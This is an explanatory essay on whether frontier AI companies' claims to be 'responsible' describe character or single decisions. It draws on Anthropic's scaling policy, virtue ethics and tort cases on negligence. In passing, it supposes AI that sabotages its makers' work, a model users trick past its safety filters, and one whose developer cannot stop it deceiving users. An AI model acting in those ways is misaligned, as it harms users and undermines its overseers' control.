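# What "responsible" means in AI companies' safety claims: fixed property or case-by-case standard

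## What do AI companies mean when they call themselves responsible?

Companies that build advanced AI often describe themselves, their policies and their products as responsible. Several of them also warn that AI could help a small group make a biological weapon, or could sabotage the work of its own makers, yet they keep building it. They reconcile the warnings with the work by calling the work responsible, so it matters what the word commits them to. The companies with the most at stake are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI.

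Anthropic, OpenAI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have used "responsible" to describe companies, AI development and individual practices. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused for safety while others raced on, "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research". In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of November 30, 2026, OpenAI wrote of a shared interest in the "responsible development" of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Amodei recalled in an essay of the same date that many recruits joined because of "some responsible or positive practice X", a line Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* on the blog thezvi.

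Calling a developer responsible is different from calling a course of development or a single practice responsible, because a company might have one admirable practice and be reckless in everything else. Anthropic's sentence also contrasts responsible developers with "the developers with the weakest protections", who would set the pace if the responsible ones stopped.

### Five things the word can mean

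Suppose a stranger persuades a chatbot to explain how to culture a pathogen, and people fall ill. The chatbot was responsible for the outbreak in the sense that its advice helped cause it, just as a faulty gasket can be responsible for a breakdown. The engineers whose job was to block such requests were responsible in the sense of having a duty. A court might make the company pay the victims, which would make it responsible in the sense of liable. All this assumes that a company, like a normal adult and unlike a gasket, can answer for its conduct. Garrath Williams, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, treats this as a question of moral agency, and argues that organisations can be moral agents if their structure lets them deliberate, reach decisions and explain them afterwards.

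People also use "responsible" as praise, which is the virtue sense of the word. On Williams's account, others can rely on a responsible person to judge and act well, show initiative in a demanding role, and deal with the trouble when something goes wrong. She holds herself responsible, so nobody else needs to. Williams says philosophers have given this sense less attention than any of the others.

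Safety claims use "responsible" in the virtue sense, as praise. Anthropic's sentence about a pause would not make sense with "liable developers" in place of "responsible developers", because careless companies would be liable too. The same policy also uses the word in other senses, which makes them easy to confuse. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who is "responsible for the implementation of this policy", which describes a role. It also foresees AI systems that are "responsible for much of the research" behind its risk assessments, which means only that the systems would do the work. A company can hold every relevant role, and employ an officer with "responsible" in the job title, without having earned the praise.

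Whether someone is liable for a harm is also a separate question from whether they deserve praise. In one of Williams's examples, a driver who hires a car may owe part of the repair bill after an accident that was not the driver's fault. Similarly, a careful AI company might have to pay for a harm it took every sensible step to prevent, while a careless one harms nobody by luck. A clean record or a lost lawsuit is therefore only weak evidence about whether a company has the virtue of responsibility.

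Williams argues that to deserve being called responsible, an organisation must be organised well enough internally to know its own situation and its effects on others. It must be willing and able to face its failings and learn from them. Its policies must be well chosen, fit wider moral norms, and take effect. Williams adds that how far an organisation manages this depends partly on those around it, who have to form suitable expectations of it and enforce them fairly.

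The same article makes two other points that apply to AI companies. The first is that we do not normally call a dutiful child responsible, because the child obeys and does not judge for himself what he ought to do. If that is right, following even an excellent rulebook is not enough to have the virtue of responsibility. The second is that the word "responsibility" entered the modern European languages in the late eighteenth century, in debates about representative government, where responsible government meant government answerable to the people. In that older sense, nobody could be responsible just by declaring themselves so, which makes the term awkward for a company that writes its own policy and, like Anthropic, describes it as voluntary.

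### How a safety framework works

When "responsible" has a definite meaning, that meaning usually comes from a company's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve such frameworks. Only Anthropic's has "responsible" in its title. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework and xAI a Risk Management Framework, though all of them serve roughly the same purpose.

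The core of such a policy is an if-then statement: if a model turns out to be capable of something dangerous, the company will have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. Anthropic's entry for what it calls non-novel chemical and biological weapons is a good example because the company already applies the safeguards.

The process starts with tests. Specialists write questions about dangerous biology and compare the model's answers with those of experts. Companies also run uplift trials, experiments that measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. METR reports that Anthropic ran such trials with novices for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and also measured how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen. The tests have to draw out everything the model can do, since a less thorough test could lead a company to classify a dangerous model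 as safe. Seven of the twelve policies address this.

The company then compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, a model crosses the weapons threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Whether a model crosses it depends largely on what counts as significant help. In its equivalent threshold, OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed as the industry advances.

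For this threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers, filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find weaknesses, has testers attack the system, and guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The last step is a decision to proceed, delay or stop. By METR's count, nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do in response. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board's members. The board and the Trust must also approve the decision if the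 case for proceeding rests heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk that Anthropic's models add to what rivals' models would pose anyway.

Nearly every step requires judgement. Someone must decide whether the tests were hard enough, whether the help was significant, and whether the filters are good enough for release. An if-then policy usefully narrows these decisions and specifies who makes them, but it does not remove the need for judgement.

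### From "responsible AI" to "responsible scaling"

Companies called AI responsible before any of them had a policy of this kind. Google and Microsoft both published AI principles in 2018, and Microsoft later set up an Office of Responsible AI. The principles of that period dealt mostly with fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, and they covered products such as face recognition as much as a distant possible catastrophe.

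*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, is mainly about how competition can lead companies to skimp on safety. It defines responsible development as taking steps to ensure that AI systems have an acceptably low risk of harming users or society and, ideally, to make them more likely to do good. The definition is about conduct, and it sets a level of risk without reference to what anyone else is doing, but it doesn't specify how low the risk must be or who decides.

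METR introduced the "responsible scaling policy" in 2023. Scaling means making models more capable, chiefly by training them with more computing power and data. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, quotes METR's definition, under which such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can "handle safely with their current protective measures" and when it would be too dangerous to keep releasing or scaling models until those measures improve. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more have joined them since. Most of these companies kept the structure of a responsible scaling policy but gave it a different name.

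The name "responsible scaling" had annoyed people from the start, including some who liked the tests and thresholds. Critics in the AI safety community objected that it assumes a company can scale responsibly, which is the point in dispute. Similarly, the title "responsible drilling policy" would not suggest that not drilling was an option. The phrase also makes scaling the default, so anyone who wants to stop has to produce the evidence. AISafety.info records this complaint about the burden of proof, along with the charges that such policies reduce the pressure on governments to regulate and that they are promissory notes more than policies. Some critics proposed plainer names, such as "voluntary safety commitments".

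Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that these policies are "pauses done right". On this view, a good policy requires a company to stop if it reaches a threshold without the safeguards, and the company knows what it must build before it may start again. If so, the charge that the policy makes no room for stopping is unfair, but the reply is only as strong as the clause that requires the company to stop.

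In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, defended the policies on other grounds. He conceded that if-then commitments are often vague and thinly justified, and compared them to a "minimum viable product", the rough first version a software company releases to learn from. Because waiting for risk assessment like nuclear power's could take decades, he suggested that critics worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list, and eventually resolve, the open questions.

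Karnofsky's argument is a fair defence of publishing an immature policy, though it would support one of the duller names better than "responsible". Making a first attempt may well be sensible, but "responsible" describes people who have shown that others can rely on them, and a minimum viable product has not yet provided that evidence.

Amodei has since stated the disputed assumption openly. "I believe it is possible to build AI safely," he wrote in the November 2026 essay, adding that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. Stating the assumption and what would follow if it failed is better than leaving it implicit in a title, but Anthropic would still be the judge of whether it had failed. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather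 than argues, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job, and called even the best of Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate".

### Three questions that come apart

People who argue over whether a company is responsible may be answering different questions. One difference is whether they are judging the company's acts or its character. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, and in November Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its newest model. One can approve of both acts while having little idea what either company will do next year. Calling the companies "responsible developers" makes the larger claim that they have a stable tendency to act this way when the occasion arises.

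Calling a company responsible could also mean holding it to either rules or standards. A rule is set before a case arises ("no release without test X"), while a standard requires judgement in each case ("take reasonable care"). OpenAI wants industry-wide capability thresholds, which sound like rules, but expects that interpreting them will take "some degree of judgment". Anthropic has moved further toward standards. It now considers a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to ask for a strong argument that the risk is low. Mowshowitz read the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in the thezvi post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

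In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". That standard is absolute because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. The 2026 policy adds competitor clauses, which make a safeguard depend on other developers. For example, some apply if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could take over most AI research. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay its own work until it can. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

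The clause about a lead combines several of these answers. It sets an absolute requirement, a strong argument that the risk is contained, but it is a standard because how strong the argument must be is left to judgement. Whether the clause applies at all depends on Anthropic's position in the race. A rule can also be relative. For example, "release nothing that lacks a filter our nearest rival has" leaves little to judgement, but what it requires changes whenever the rival changes its filters. A company with a settled character doesn't need fixed rules, any more than a good doctor does, so evidence that a company has loosened its rules doesn't by itself show that its character is worse. Evidence that it delayed a release by six weeks also doesn't show how much risk it would accept in the seventh week.

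## Does "responsible" describe a company's character or a single decision?

A company that delays a model by six weeks has made one careful decision. Whether that makes it a responsible company depends on how acts relate to character, which philosophers dispute, and on whether a company can have a character.

### A steady readiness to meet changing demands

In *Responsibility as a Virtue*, Williams (2008) describes responsibility, in the virtue sense, as "the readiness to respond to a plurality of normative demands" (quoted in Nicole Vincent, 2009, *Responsibility: distinguishing virtue from capacity*). A normative demand is anything that ought to count when someone decides what to do, such as the duties of a job or ordinary decency towards strangers.

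These demands often conflict. Suppose an AI company discovers, a month after releasing a model, that users can trick it into bypassing its safety filters. Hospitals now depend on the model, so shutting it off suddenly would hurt patients, but leaving it running would put the public at risk. The company should also warn its customers, and perhaps its rivals, since the trick would work on their models too. If the trick produces instructions for a weapon, a responsible company might shut the model off that night. If it produces only rude jokes, the same company might take two weeks to fix it. The company is equally ready to weigh the demands in both cases, so a trait can be stable while the behaviour it calls for varies a great deal.

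If responsibility means responding to many demands, the worst way to fail at it is to attend to one demand and ignore the rest. A company can do this by thinking only about catastrophes while cheating its customers, or by serving its customers well without asking who else might get hurt. Predictability alone is a poor test of responsibility, because attending to only one demand also makes a company more consistent, as when it always puts the launch date first.

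Some of the demands of responsibility arise from other people's failures. In Vincent's summary of Williams's account, responsible people can tell whether others are meeting their duties. When others are not, responsible people report the neglect to the proper authorities, and may take over the task themselves if nobody else can deal with it. A company might cite this as a reason to build what careless rivals would otherwise build, though on this account it would report the rivals to the authorities first.

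### Are good intentions enough?

Williams also holds that responsible agents must be able to judge for themselves and respond appropriately, which is why he thinks we do not normally call a dutiful child responsible. Vincent thinks we do, and illustrates this with two children. Jane, who is eight, gets herself up in the morning, makes her own lunch, does her homework and looks out for her older brother. Her brother John, who is seventeen, skips school, gets into trouble with his teachers when he goes, and cannot be trusted to mind her. His behaviour annoys his family so much because they have seen what he can do when he tries.

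Vincent concludes that Jane is responsible although she lacks an adult's powers of judgement, while John has those powers and is irresponsible. A person needs only an earnest willingness to do the right thing, and a history that shows it, to deserve to be called responsible.

Capacity still matters when something goes wrong, because a lack of it can excuse someone from blame. If Jane, who is eight, leaves the front door unlocked, we blame her less because of her age. A good history can be a reason to forgive someone, but it is not an excuse. If John had been a model citizen until his first offence, he would still be to blame for it, though his family might forgive him. Vincent adds that incapacity does not excuse people who caused it themselves, such as drunk drivers.

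The argument works only if we share the intuition about Jane. Williams could reply that "responsible little girl" praises her by a child's standards, much as a six-year-old can be strong for her age without being strong compared with adults. Vincent concedes that we could reserve "responsible" for people with both the willingness and the capacity, but prefers to call them "paragons of responsibility", so that we can still praise Jane without blaming her as we would an adult.

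A well-meaning developer might test its models honestly and publish the bad results, but not know how to stop them deceiving users. On Vincent's view, this developer can be responsible if its history bears out its good intentions. On Williams's view, the answer depends on which capacity it lacks, because Williams requires the ability to judge and respond, not mastery of the technology. A developer that recognises it cannot control a model can respond appropriately by not building or releasing it. It would fail Williams's test if it could not recognise the danger, or if it recognised the danger but could not afford to stop.

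Vincent's view is also less lenient towards this developer than it first appears. Jane cannot help being eight, but the developer chose to build a model it could not control, so it cannot use that lack of control as an excuse if the model does harm. It is also hard to see how a company that earnestly wanted to do the right thing could knowingly deploy a model it could not control without some further justification.

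### Can a release be more responsible than the company behind it?

People apply virtue words both to persons ("she is brave") and to acts ("that was brave"). Hurka (2006), in *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions*, asks which use is basic. The dispositional view, which goes back to Aristotle, says the use for persons is. On this view, an act is brave only if it has the right motive and comes from a firmly brave character. An act that doesn't come from such a character is merely the kind of thing a brave person would do.

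Hurka defends the occurrent-state view, on which an act's virtue depends only on the agent's motive at the time. An occurrent state is one that someone is in at a given moment, like a pang of sympathy, rather than a standing tendency to feel such pangs. On this view, a brave person is simply someone disposed to perform brave acts and to have brave desires and feelings.

Hurka gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. No committee would refuse him a medal because the act might have been out of character. Similarly, we can tell a friend "that was uncharacteristically generous of you" without contradicting ourselves. Hurka also compares two acts with the same motive, equally strong, where only one comes from a stable trait. The person with the trait will probably do more good over a lifetime, but Hurka sees no reason to think that person's act is any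 better than the other.

Hurka argues that out-of-character acts sometimes come from strong motives. A defender of the dispositional view might say they usually come from whims that a modest temptation would have defeated, and Hurka agrees that this is often true. But a soldier who has been timid all his life may, in one moment, care enough about his comrades to die for them. A stable motive can also be weak, if nothing stronger has ever opposed it. For example, a company that has put safety ahead of minor inconvenience for ten years may have a very stable habit but only a weak motive.

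Suppose a company with a poor record finds that its new model gives too much help with pathogens, holds it back for three months and fixes the problem. On the dispositional view, the eventual release is what a responsible company would have done, but is not itself responsible. On Hurka's view, it is responsible if the company acted out of concern for the people at risk. If the company acted only to placate a regulator, it did the right thing without showing any virtue.

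Suppose next that a company with an excellent record rushes out a model with half the tests unfinished. On both the dispositional and occurrent-state views, a good record cannot make a careless release responsible. Concern for the people at risk did not guide this release, and Aristotle required the right motive as well as the right character. The company may still be responsible on the whole, since one lapse need not destroy a trait, and its record may be a reason to forgive it. Hurka and the Aristotelians disagree only about whether one good release by the company with the poor record counts as responsible.

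Hurka notes that some virtue words can describe an act whatever its motive. For example, a shopkeeper who gives correct change acts justly even if he does it only to keep his customers. "Responsible release" often seems to work the same way. People who use the phrase mostly want to know whether the developer finished the tests and whether the filters worked, and they would still use it if they learned that the company mainly feared a lawsuit. If so, a company can make any number of responsible releases without having the virtue of responsibility.

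Luvisotto and Roessler, in *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*, think Hurka separates acts from character too sharply. They imagine the committee awarding the medal while stating on record that it does not mean to imply the sergeant is brave, which would be about as odd as withholding the medal. They conclude that an act does reflect on the person, but that character can be patchy. One brave act shows that the soldier has some bravery, even if he would run away next week.

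Luvisotto and Roessler also doubt that we can always understand a motive without knowing the character behind it. In their example, a person has good reason to accept a job, because it pays more, and good reason to refuse it, because it involves more teaching. If the person accepts, the salary does not fully explain why, because the teaching would have explained a refusal equally well. It helps to know that this person is slightly greedy and so gives the money more weight.

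Frontier developers usually have respectable reasons both to release a model and to wait, and they can cite whichever reasons fit what they did. Outsiders therefore learn rather little from the reason a company gives for a single decision. If the same kind of reason prevails across many decisions, outsiders have much better evidence of what motivated the company, including in that single decision.

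In *Dispositional Character, and the Value of Acts*, Cokelet concedes that an act is no better for coming from a reliable trait, but argues that it can be better for coming from someone with better values. Jumping on a grenade is more courageous if the soldier values his life properly than if he thinks it nearly worthless. By the same reasoning, holding back a lucrative model reflects better on a company that wanted the money than on one that expected the model to flop.

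Mueller (2025), in *Rethinking Epistemic Responsibilist Virtue*, agrees with Hurka that acts are more basic than traits. The article is about intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness, but its definition of a trait is useful here. An agent has a virtue if it performs the virtuous act in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations. On this definition, traits come in degrees and can be narrow, so someone may be conscientious about Camus but careless about Foucault.

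On that definition, "responsible developer" is incomplete until someone specifies which situations count. A company may be careful about biological weapons but careless about what its chatbot tells teenagers. It may also stop being careful when it loses its lead. Since the definition also covers possible situations, whether a company is responsible depends partly on what it would have done in situations that never happened, such as a rival launching first.

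### Can a company have a character at all?

All of this assumes that companies have motives and traits. In *The Law's Missing Account of Corporate Character*, Diamantis (2019) observes that people commonly call companies honest or deceitful, and that the law has doctrines for attributing acts and mental states to a company but none for identifying its character. Diamantis wants the law to develop one. Caulfield and Laufer (2019), in *Assessing Corporate Character as a Basis for Criminal Sentencing*, are less sure, and ask whether corporate character is more than a metaphor.

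The philosopher Peter French influentially argued that companies are at least agents. A company has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of positions and rules that turn individuals' decisions into the company's. An engineer who puts a model online without telling anyone has released it as an individual, whereas the company releases it if the chief executive and the safety officer approve the release under its procedure. Critics object that companies often ignore the chart when making decisions, and that only beings with minds can intend anything.

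Christian List and Philip Pettit based a stronger argument on the theory of voting. It relies on the fact that a group can reach a conclusion that few or none of its members accept. Suppose three directors must decide whether to release a model. The company's policy is to release it if the tests were thorough, the safeguards work and the model's weights are secure. The directors vote on each condition separately.

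| | Tests thorough? | Safeguards work? | Weights secure? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the policy |

Every condition for release passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the model, although each director thinks it should not. If the board voted directly on the release, it would reject it despite having accepted every condition. If the company goes ahead, it seems to be acting on a view of its own, for which no director is fully responsible.

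Moen (2024), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, replies that this argument neglects members' ability to vote strategically. In the example, Director A could foresee the result and vote that the safeguards do not work, which would give Director B a majority and stop the release. Moen argues that because members can control the group's attitudes in this way, they are responsible for what the group does. The reply is convincing for a board of three people who know each other's views, but it is harder to apply to a large company, where the person who designs a test, the person who runs it and the person who signs the report may never meet.

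Being an agent is also not enough for having virtues. Miranda Fricker has argued that groups can have virtues that their members lack in private life. In one of her examples, the committee members of an amateur dramatics society may not care much about the society as individuals, but as a committee they are wholeheartedly committed to its survival. Cordell (2017), in *Group Virtues*, answers that each of them does care when acting as a committee member, and that the committee has no virtue beyond those individual commitments.

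Fricker herself does not count every good result as a virtue. If all the members of a debating society are prejudiced and their prejudices happen to cancel out, the society is neutral only by accident, because nobody in it is aiming for neutrality. An AI company would be similar if a reckless sales team and an overcautious safety team kept cancelling each other out. Cordell points out that someone might deliberately pick the prejudiced debaters to get a balanced debate. Likewise, a founder who set the two teams against each other on purpose would deserve some credit for the outcome.

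Baddorf and McKay (2024) take a middle position in *A Theory of Collective Virtue*. They doubt that companies have minds but think companies can still have virtues, because companies can have reasonably broad and stable dispositions that closely imitate human ones. These dispositions must imitate human ones in both function and content. Courage, for example, helps a person work out what to do in danger and then do it, and an organisation's procedures can serve the same function. The content of courage includes an attitude towards danger, and an organisation can have an official stance on danger just as a government can have one on immigration.

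Cordell would call such dispositions desirable structural features, and Baddorf and McKay partly sympathise. They keep the word "virtue" mainly because it makes sense to admire or disdain an organisation for its character, whereas a structure doesn't merit admiration just for being useful. On Cordell's view, someone judging an AI company should look at the attitudes staff bring to their work. On Baddorf and McKay's, the relevant evidence is what the organisation reliably does, including when individual members have other priorities.

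The two views also differ on what happens when people leave. Baddorf and McKay are concerned with organisations that can survive losing at least some of their members. If half the safety staff resign and their replacements run equally hard tests with the same power to stop a launch, the company could keep its disposition. On Cordell's view, it would keep the virtue only if the replacements also took on the commitment.

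A new chief executive is a harder case, because leaders can rewrite a company's procedures, and new owners can replace the leaders. How long a company's character lasts therefore depends partly on whether anything stops its leaders and owners from changing it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could be such a check, but only if the trustees care about safety and are willing to use their power over board seats. Without a check, praise that a company earned under its old leaders may no longer apply after they leave.

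### Do circumstances matter more than character?

Situationists hold that even human beings mostly lack broad, stable character traits, and that seemingly trivial features of a situation explain much of what people do. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to a nearby building to give a short talk. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan and others on jobs for seminary graduates. The experimenters told some students that they were late, others that they were just on time, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning, who was working for the experimenters.

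Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those who were on time and 10% of those who were late. The topic of the talk made no significant difference, and the students' questionnaire answers about their religious motives did not predict who would help. The sample of forty was small, and a single encounter cannot show whether some students are consistently more helpful than others. But the experimenters randomly assigned the students to be early or late, so the late ones were presumably no worse as people, and hurry is the natural explanation for the gap.

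Hurka replies that such findings do not undermine the occurrent-state view. If a student stopped out of concern for the man, the act was virtuous, whatever caused the concern. The practical lesson is that we can get more generous acts by putting people in situations that encourage them.

That reply still allows praise for single acts, but calling a company a responsible developer implies a lasting trait. Mueller describes a dilemma that situationists pose for such traits. If a virtue means behaving well in every type of situation, psychological research suggests that hardly anyone has it. If it means behaving well only in particular circumstances, it seems too slight to deserve much praise. Mueller answers that traits come in degrees, from very narrow to very broad. Baddorf and McKay add that if human traits are narrower than we tend to think, a company's traits need not be very broad to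 count as virtues either. That may settle whether a company can have virtues, but a narrow virtue gives people little basis for predicting how the company will behave when it is behind schedule.

Companies also have more control over their circumstances than the seminary students had. The experimenters made the students hurry, whereas a company sets most of its employees' deadlines, chooses what to pay bonuses for, and decides whether a tester who finds a problem may stop a launch. If circumstances drive behaviour, a company can make its staff more careful by setting these conditions well, and conditions that last are plausibly what Baddorf and McKay would call its character. A company has far less control over pressure from rivals and investors, but it can prepare for that pressure, for instance by giving the power to delay a release to people whose pay does not depend on the launch.

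## Should responsibility be judged by fixed rules or by judgement in each case?

Anyone who can delay a release needs a way to decide when to do so. A company could give that person a rule, such as "no release until outside testers have spent two weeks failing to break the filters", or a standard, such as "no release until the filters are good enough". American courts faced a similar choice in the 1920s and 1930s over what drivers must do at railway crossings, and the Supreme Court changed its mind within seven years.

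### Two accidents at railway crossings

A train killed Nathan Goodman at a crossing he knew well. By his widow's account, a building hid the line from him until his truck was about 20 feet from the first rail. He had slowed to five or six miles an hour, but the train was going at least 60. His widow sued the railway and won a jury verdict, but the Supreme Court overturned it. Writing for the court in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman*, Holmes (1927) said that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of the vehicle. He accepted that juries usually decide how much care a situation requires, but thought that when the answer is clear, courts should settle it "once for all". He called this a standard, though it is really a rule, because it tells drivers what to do before they reach the crossing.

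In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court retreated from Holmes's earlier opinion. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, had stopped his truck, looked and listened. Boxcars on a side track blocked his view, and he heard neither bell nor whistle. He drove on, and a passenger train hit him. The lower courts relied on Holmes's opinion and ruled against him.

Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that getting out might not have helped, because a train moving at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds and could arrive while the driver was walking back to his seat. If Pokora had left the truck on the side track, the boxcars might have rolled into it. Cardozo agreed that Goodman deserved to lose, since Goodman had 18 feet in which he could plainly see the train, but he refused to make every driver get out. He urged caution in turning ideas of prudent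 behaviour into rules of law, especially with "no background of experience" behind them. Hardly any drivers got out to look, so Holmes had not based the rule on what careful drivers did. The court left it to a jury to decide whether Pokora had been careful enough.

AI companies have even less experience to draw on than the courts had with motorists. Nobody has decades of records showing which tests catch a model that could help someone build a weapon, so a fixed list could easily require useless tests and omit important ones. But under Holmes's rule, drivers could know in advance what to do, and anyone could check afterwards whether they had done it. After *Pokora*, a driver with a blocked view might not learn what care required until a jury decided after an accident.

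### When is a rule worth the trouble of writing?

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice largely as a question of cost. Rules usually cost more to create because someone has to work out the right answer in advance, while standards cost more to use, for people deciding how to act and for whoever later judges what they did.

In a made-up example, a good rule for testing models costs $10 million to research and $100,000 to apply to each release. A vague standard costs $1 million to write, but each release then needs $1 million of expert argument about whether the company has met it. After ten releases, each approach has cost $11 million, and the rule is cheaper from then on. A rule is therefore a better investment when similar cases keep coming up, but a poor one if the models change so much that it needs rewriting after every second release.

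Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow a norm if they can easily find out what it requires of them. An engineer who has to run test X on Thursday will probably run it. If the instruction is to take reasonable care, the engineer has to guess what somebody will later think was reasonable, and may take too little care or too much.

Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from how detailed a norm is. "No release above 50 points on this benchmark" is a simple rule, while a standard can run to pages listing everything a judge should consider. A safety policy can therefore be long without being strict.

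### The Hand formula

A standard such as "take reasonable care" need not be subjective. The best-known attempt to make it precise is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The case was about a barge, the *Anna C*, that sank in New York in January 1944 with a cargo of flour.

A tug's crew handled a barge's mooring lines carelessly, and the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Two tugs with pumps were close enough to save it, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, who was supposed to look after the barge, had left 21 hours earlier and later made up a story about his absence. The court had to decide whether the bargee's absence made the barge's owner partly at fault.

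Judge Learned Hand went through the earlier cases and found no general rule about when a bargee may go ashore. He thought there could not be one, because the danger depends on the weather and on how crowded the harbour is. Instead he named three things that matter: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the loss if it does (L), and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault for leaving out a precaution if

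B < P × L.

The court decided only that the owner of a barge in a busy wartime harbour should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away.

An AI company could use the same formula to decide whether to delay a model. Say a delay costs $50 million and lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. P here is that reduction, one in a thousand, because the delay does not remove the whole risk.

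| Loss if the accident happens (L) | Reduction in its chance (P) | P × L | Must the company accept the $50 million delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1 percentage points | $10 million | No |
| $1 trillion | 0.1 percentage points | $1 billion | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 0.001 percentage points | $10 million | No |

With a loss of $10 billion, the delay costs five times what it saves on average. With a loss of $1 trillion, it saves twenty times what it costs. But if the company's experts think the delay reduces the risk by only a hundredth as much, it again costs more than it saves. For the trillion-dollar accident, the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of the accident by one in 20,000, and nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely. Because the standard depends on that estimate, two honest teams could easily apply it and reach opposite conclusions.

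Hand came to much the same view of his own formula. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), he had to decide whether a driver who skidded on a frozen patch of road had been grossly negligent. He wrote that attempts to quantify negligence are "illusory", because the statistics needed to estimate the probabilities are never available. In his view the formula is useful, if at all, for drawing attention to the factor that decides the case. It does that for the AI company. Everyone roughly agrees on the cost of the delay, so the company can argue instead about how much the delay would lower the risk.

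Very large losses cause another difficulty. If L is human extinction, and someone insists that this loss is infinite, then any chance of preventing it justifies a delay of any length. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on the safety of engineered systems, notice this problem in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and point to a principle from British safety regulation. Under it, companies must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop only when the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This is stricter than Hand's formula. The delay in the first row costs five times its benefit, so Hand would excuse the company, while a British regulator might still ask whether five times is grossly disproportionate. The principle still requires an estimate, since one cannot say a cost is out of proportion to an improvement without some idea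 of how big the improvement is.

### Is it enough to be as careful as everyone else?

A company that can't estimate its risk might fall back on doing what its rivals do. In 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale hit, and two of the barges sank off New Jersey. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of the morning's weather forecast. The evening forecast was worse, but the masters of the two tugs didn't hear it because their own radios weren't working. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and only one shipping line on that coast supplied them.

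Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and courts must in the end decide what is required. A radio was cheap, fairly reliable, and the only way to learn about some dangers. Hand also treated the one line that supplied radios as evidence against the rest. He wrote that when some people in a trade think a device necessary, we may at least say that they were right and the others were too slack.

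Even if every frontier developer skips a cheap and useful test, then, skipping it may still be irresponsible. And if one of them starts running it, the others have less of an excuse. Anthropic's 2026 policy has a clause roughly like this. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match or exceed it. But it "will not necessarily delay" its own work in the meantime, whereas Hand did not give the tugs' owner extra time to catch up.

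Hand still gave custom some weight. In the *Anna C* case, 15 years later, the Second Circuit left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night and suggested that custom might settle the question. Custom is better evidence when people in a trade have had time to learn from accidents, as New York's bargemen had. Frontier developers have had only a few years, so a practice they all share is weaker evidence.

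### From lists of controls to strong arguments

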